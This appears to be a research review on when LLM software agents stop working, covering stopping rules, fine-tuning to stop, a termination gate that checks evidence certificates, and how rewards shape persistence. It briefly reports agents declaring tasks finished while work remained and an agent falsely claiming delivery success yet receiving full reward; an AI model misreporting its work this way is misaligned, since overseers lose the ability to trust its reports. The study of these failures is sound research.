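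Yang and colleagues' main rule ends the run when the agent's own tests pass twice on the same patch. In a planned replication on 386 new runs of Qwen3.6-27B, it reduced the cost of running the model by 22.8% and the share of tasks solved by 1.0 percentage point. They had decided in advance to accept the rule only if the 95% confidence interval excluded a loss of more than 2 percentage points. The saving is clear, but the interval did not exclude a loss that large, so the effect on quality is uncertain.

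They explain the effect on quality with an exact identity:

ΔQ = −r·u·δ

ΔQ is the change in the share of tasks solved, r is the share of runs that the rule stops, and u is the share of stopped runs in which the agent would otherwise have ended with a different patch. δ, the net repair per change, is the share of those later changes that would have fixed a failing patch minus the share that would have broken a correct one.

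For example, suppose the rule stops 500 of 1,000 runs, so r = 0.5. In 50 of the 500, the agent would have changed the patch, so u = 0.1. Eight of these changes would have fixed a failing patch, three would have broken a correct one, and the other 39 would not have changed the result. Then δ = (8 − 3)/50 = 0.1 and ΔQ = −0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.005, or five fewer tasks solved. If the agent would have changed 200 patches with the same δ, the rule would have lost 20 tasks.

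The value of continuing depended heavily on the scaffold. With Qwen3.6-27B, the net repair per change (δ) was 0.07 in mini-SWE-agent and 0.08 in SWE-agent, a more elaborate scaffold. The agent changed its patch after the stopping point in 10% of the stopped runs in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 40% in SWE-agent. The same stopping rule therefore lowered the score by 0.3 points in mini-SWE-agent and 2.8 points in SWE-agent. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, δ was −0.18, so later changes broke more patches than they repaired, and stopping early raised the score by 0.9 points.

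The agents had good reason to keep checking their patches after their own tests passed, since the hidden tests failed in about 30% of those runs. But in mini-SWE-agent, only 2 to 6% of the runs with a passing test had a faulty patch that passed the test and was later fixed, so most of the extra work had no effect on the result. More of the extra work was useful in SWE-agent, but it was also expensive, and the rule would have cut costs by 54.2%.

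### Telling an agent to stop

The prompt appears to explain only part of this extra work. The official prompt for mini-SWE-agent includes an instruction to test edge cases before finishing. When Yang and colleagues replaced it with an instruction to submit as soon as the fix worked and the relevant tests passed, the cost fell by only 8.4% and the runs became about one step shorter. Applying the stopping rule to these runs would still have saved 36%.

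Other scaffolds prompt agents to keep working. In one condition, *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tells agents not to stop until the work is fully done and sends them back to work up to six times if they stop early. But for Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, the prompt seems to be a minor cause.

Yang and colleagues also asked the agent, after its first passing test, whether it would submit now. It answered yes in only 6 to 7% of 439 cases. In 61 to 72% of the cases where it chose to continue, the patch already passed the hidden tests. If the model had registered that the task was complete and a gate had blocked only the stop action, it should have answered yes more often. But the question was about what the agent would do, so a gate on the decision to submit could also have affected the answer.

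A fresh copy of the model, which saw only the bug report, the patch and the passing test, was also cautious about stopping. It chose to continue on 160 of 272 patches that passed the hidden tests. This copy had no long history of tool calls, so imitation of earlier calls cannot explain its caution. A low estimate that the work was complete explains it better than a gate that prevented stopping despite a high estimate.

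### Training an agent to stop

Fine-tuning worked better than prompting. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 215 examples in which the agent submitted at the point the rule would have chosen, and 896 from earlier in its own runs in which it continued as before. They then tested the agent on 256 other tasks without a stopping rule in its scaffold. Across six training runs, cost fell by an average of 30.0% and the solve rate by 1.2 points. The change in solve rate ranged from −3.1 to +1.2 points, so a meaningful loss remains possible.

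Three control experiments show that the stop examples mattered:

- Training on the same runs without stop examples saved nothing, and the cost rose by 9.0%.
- With stop examples at random earlier points, the agent gave up too soon and solved only 2.2% of the tasks.
- With stop examples at realistic times but not at a passing test, the agent solved 14.6 points fewer tasks than the properly trained one.

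The model therefore learned to connect stopping with its test results, rather than just to stop more often. In the toy formula, reducing the bias b would make the agent stop more often at every stage, as it did after training on random stops. The successful training must instead have increased the effect of the evidence. It could have done this by strengthening the coupling or by opening a gate, and the results do not show which.

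The agent had more difficulty learning to recognise a correct patch. In SWE-agent, Yang and colleagues trained it to stop at the first passing test where the patch also passed the hidden tests. Stopping there would have preserved the base agent's score, but the trained agent scored 4.5 points lower. It seems to have learned to stop when tests pass, but not to tell which passing tests indicate a correct patch. This suggests that part of the problem is that the agent's representation of completion is missing or unreliable, although 115 training tasks may have been too few to learn the distinction.

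Neither the escalation tool nor the training locates a mechanism inside the model, but the trained agent offers a way to look for one. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small matrices to them. When the tests pass for the second time, researchers could turn off these matrices one layer at a time to see which ones the agent needs in order to stop. This would show where the training had its effect, but not necessarily why the original model kept working instead of stopping.

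### A gate that blocks completion

A scaffold can also contain a real gate that prevents the agent from stopping. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, describes one called Evidence-Carrying Termination. When the agent proposes to finish, it must submit a certificate that lists each required answer, the tool results that support it and the calculation that connects them. A program then makes several checks:

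1. The certificate belongs to this task and this record of tool results.
2. It contains every required answer.
3. Each cited result exists, came from a successful call and concerns the right subject and dates.
4. Repeating the calculation gives the stated answer.

If any check fails, the program returns "continue" with the reasons. For example, an agent that reports sales for March but cites the record for February has to keep working, even if the number is right.

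Liu compared this gate with an existing controller in which a critic judges whether the agent can stop. The agents started either with enough evidence or with some missing. When evidence was missing, the controller allowed the agent to finish without support in 40 of 66 runs, while the gate never did. Across both starting points, agents with the gate completed 97 of 132 runs with proper support, compared with 92 for the controller. The gate added an average of 0.9 turns and 4,653 tokens per run.

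The tasks were synthetic, and most of the faults were of kinds the program checks for, so the gate will probably perform worse on faults its designer did not anticipate. It also depends on a correct list of required answers and an accurate record of the tool results.

This gate satisfies all four tests for gating. The proposed answer exists, proposing it is not enough to end the run, a separate program controls its release, and the condition for release is explicit. Liu also removed individual checks and tested the program on a set of prepared cases. Without the check that all answers were present, the program accepted all 36 incomplete certificates it had previously rejected.

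The navigation system in *NavHarness* (2026) can also block the model's stop command and return evidence against stopping. Like the messages GitHub's program inserts, this can prolong a run after the model has tried to end it.

Developers have good reason to add these gates, because agents often stop too early. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that handle administrative cases for patients. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent declared the case finished while required work remained.

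### Does training reward finishing?

Chen and colleagues suggest that agents persist because developers train them to complete tasks. They did not test this by training a model, but some evidence comes from how other researchers reward agents in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

Many rewards depend mainly on the result. *T1* (2026) gives an agent credit for each automated check its work passes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that a reward for correct answers does not indicate when a model has enough evidence. In a case from *EnvOpt* (2026), an agent that admitted a failed delivery and one that falsely claimed success both received the full reward.

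A reward for correctness alone gives an agent no reason to save steps. If a patch has a 70% chance of being correct after 12 steps and a 72% chance after 32, continuing has the higher expected reward. *Bench2Robust* (2026) uses a reward that falls by 0.02 for each step after the twelfth, down to a minimum of 0.3. If we ignore partial credit, the expected reward is then 0.70 for stopping after 12 steps and 0.72 × 0.6 = 0.43 for continuing to 32. But the agent gets no positive reward for correctly giving up on an impossible task.

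Fan, He and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence by changing the training. In *CaPtain*, they trained a small model to control a robot arm. A successful run earned a reward of 1 if the agent declared that it had finished and 0.25 if it did not. They also trained versions using different methods of assigning credit to steps.

| Version | Runs that reached the goal (of 240) | Of these, runs without a declaration |
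|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 133 | 8 (6%) |
| Main method | 174 | 15 (9%) |
| Elapsed time affects each step's credit | 167 | 33 (20%) |
| No separate credit for each step, no early stopping | 119 | 37 (31%) |

Changes to the training therefore affected whether the agent declared success as well as whether it achieved it. When elapsed time affected the credit, more runs reached the limit of 60 requests (42.5% compared with 28.3%). Fan and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Another version, by contrast, was penalised less for failures that ended early, and it eventually quit every run without declaring success.

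Imitation can affect persistence too. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained the same model on the same completed runs, cut off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. They report that the model trained with the shortest cutoff tended to stop too early. This may be because a short cutoff leaves the stop action only in runs that finished quickly. When the cutoff rose from about 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, the number of successful attempts hardly changed (111 and 110), but the average successful run grew from 10.8 to 12.7 steps. Dang and colleagues interpret this as too much persistence, although the longer runs may also have involved harder tasks.

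Reinforcement learning does not always make agents persist. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) found that standard training did not teach models to keep looking after a failed attempt, but that they learned to do so when the researchers prevented failed attempts from ending the search during training. The early finishes in *BABA-Bench* are also difficult to explain if training just makes agents keep going. A reward for finishing might make agents both stop too early and continue too long, by encouraging them to claim success when they can and to keep trying when they would otherwise have to admit failure. But this explanation predicts little unless it specifies which training leads to which error.

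Even a confirmed effect of training would not rule out a gate, since training could have created one. Researchers could narrow down the cause by saving versions of a model during training and testing them on the same finished tasks. If later versions continued for longer, researchers could check whether the completion signal had weakened, whether it had less effect on the stopping margin, or whether the tendency to continue had grown stronger.
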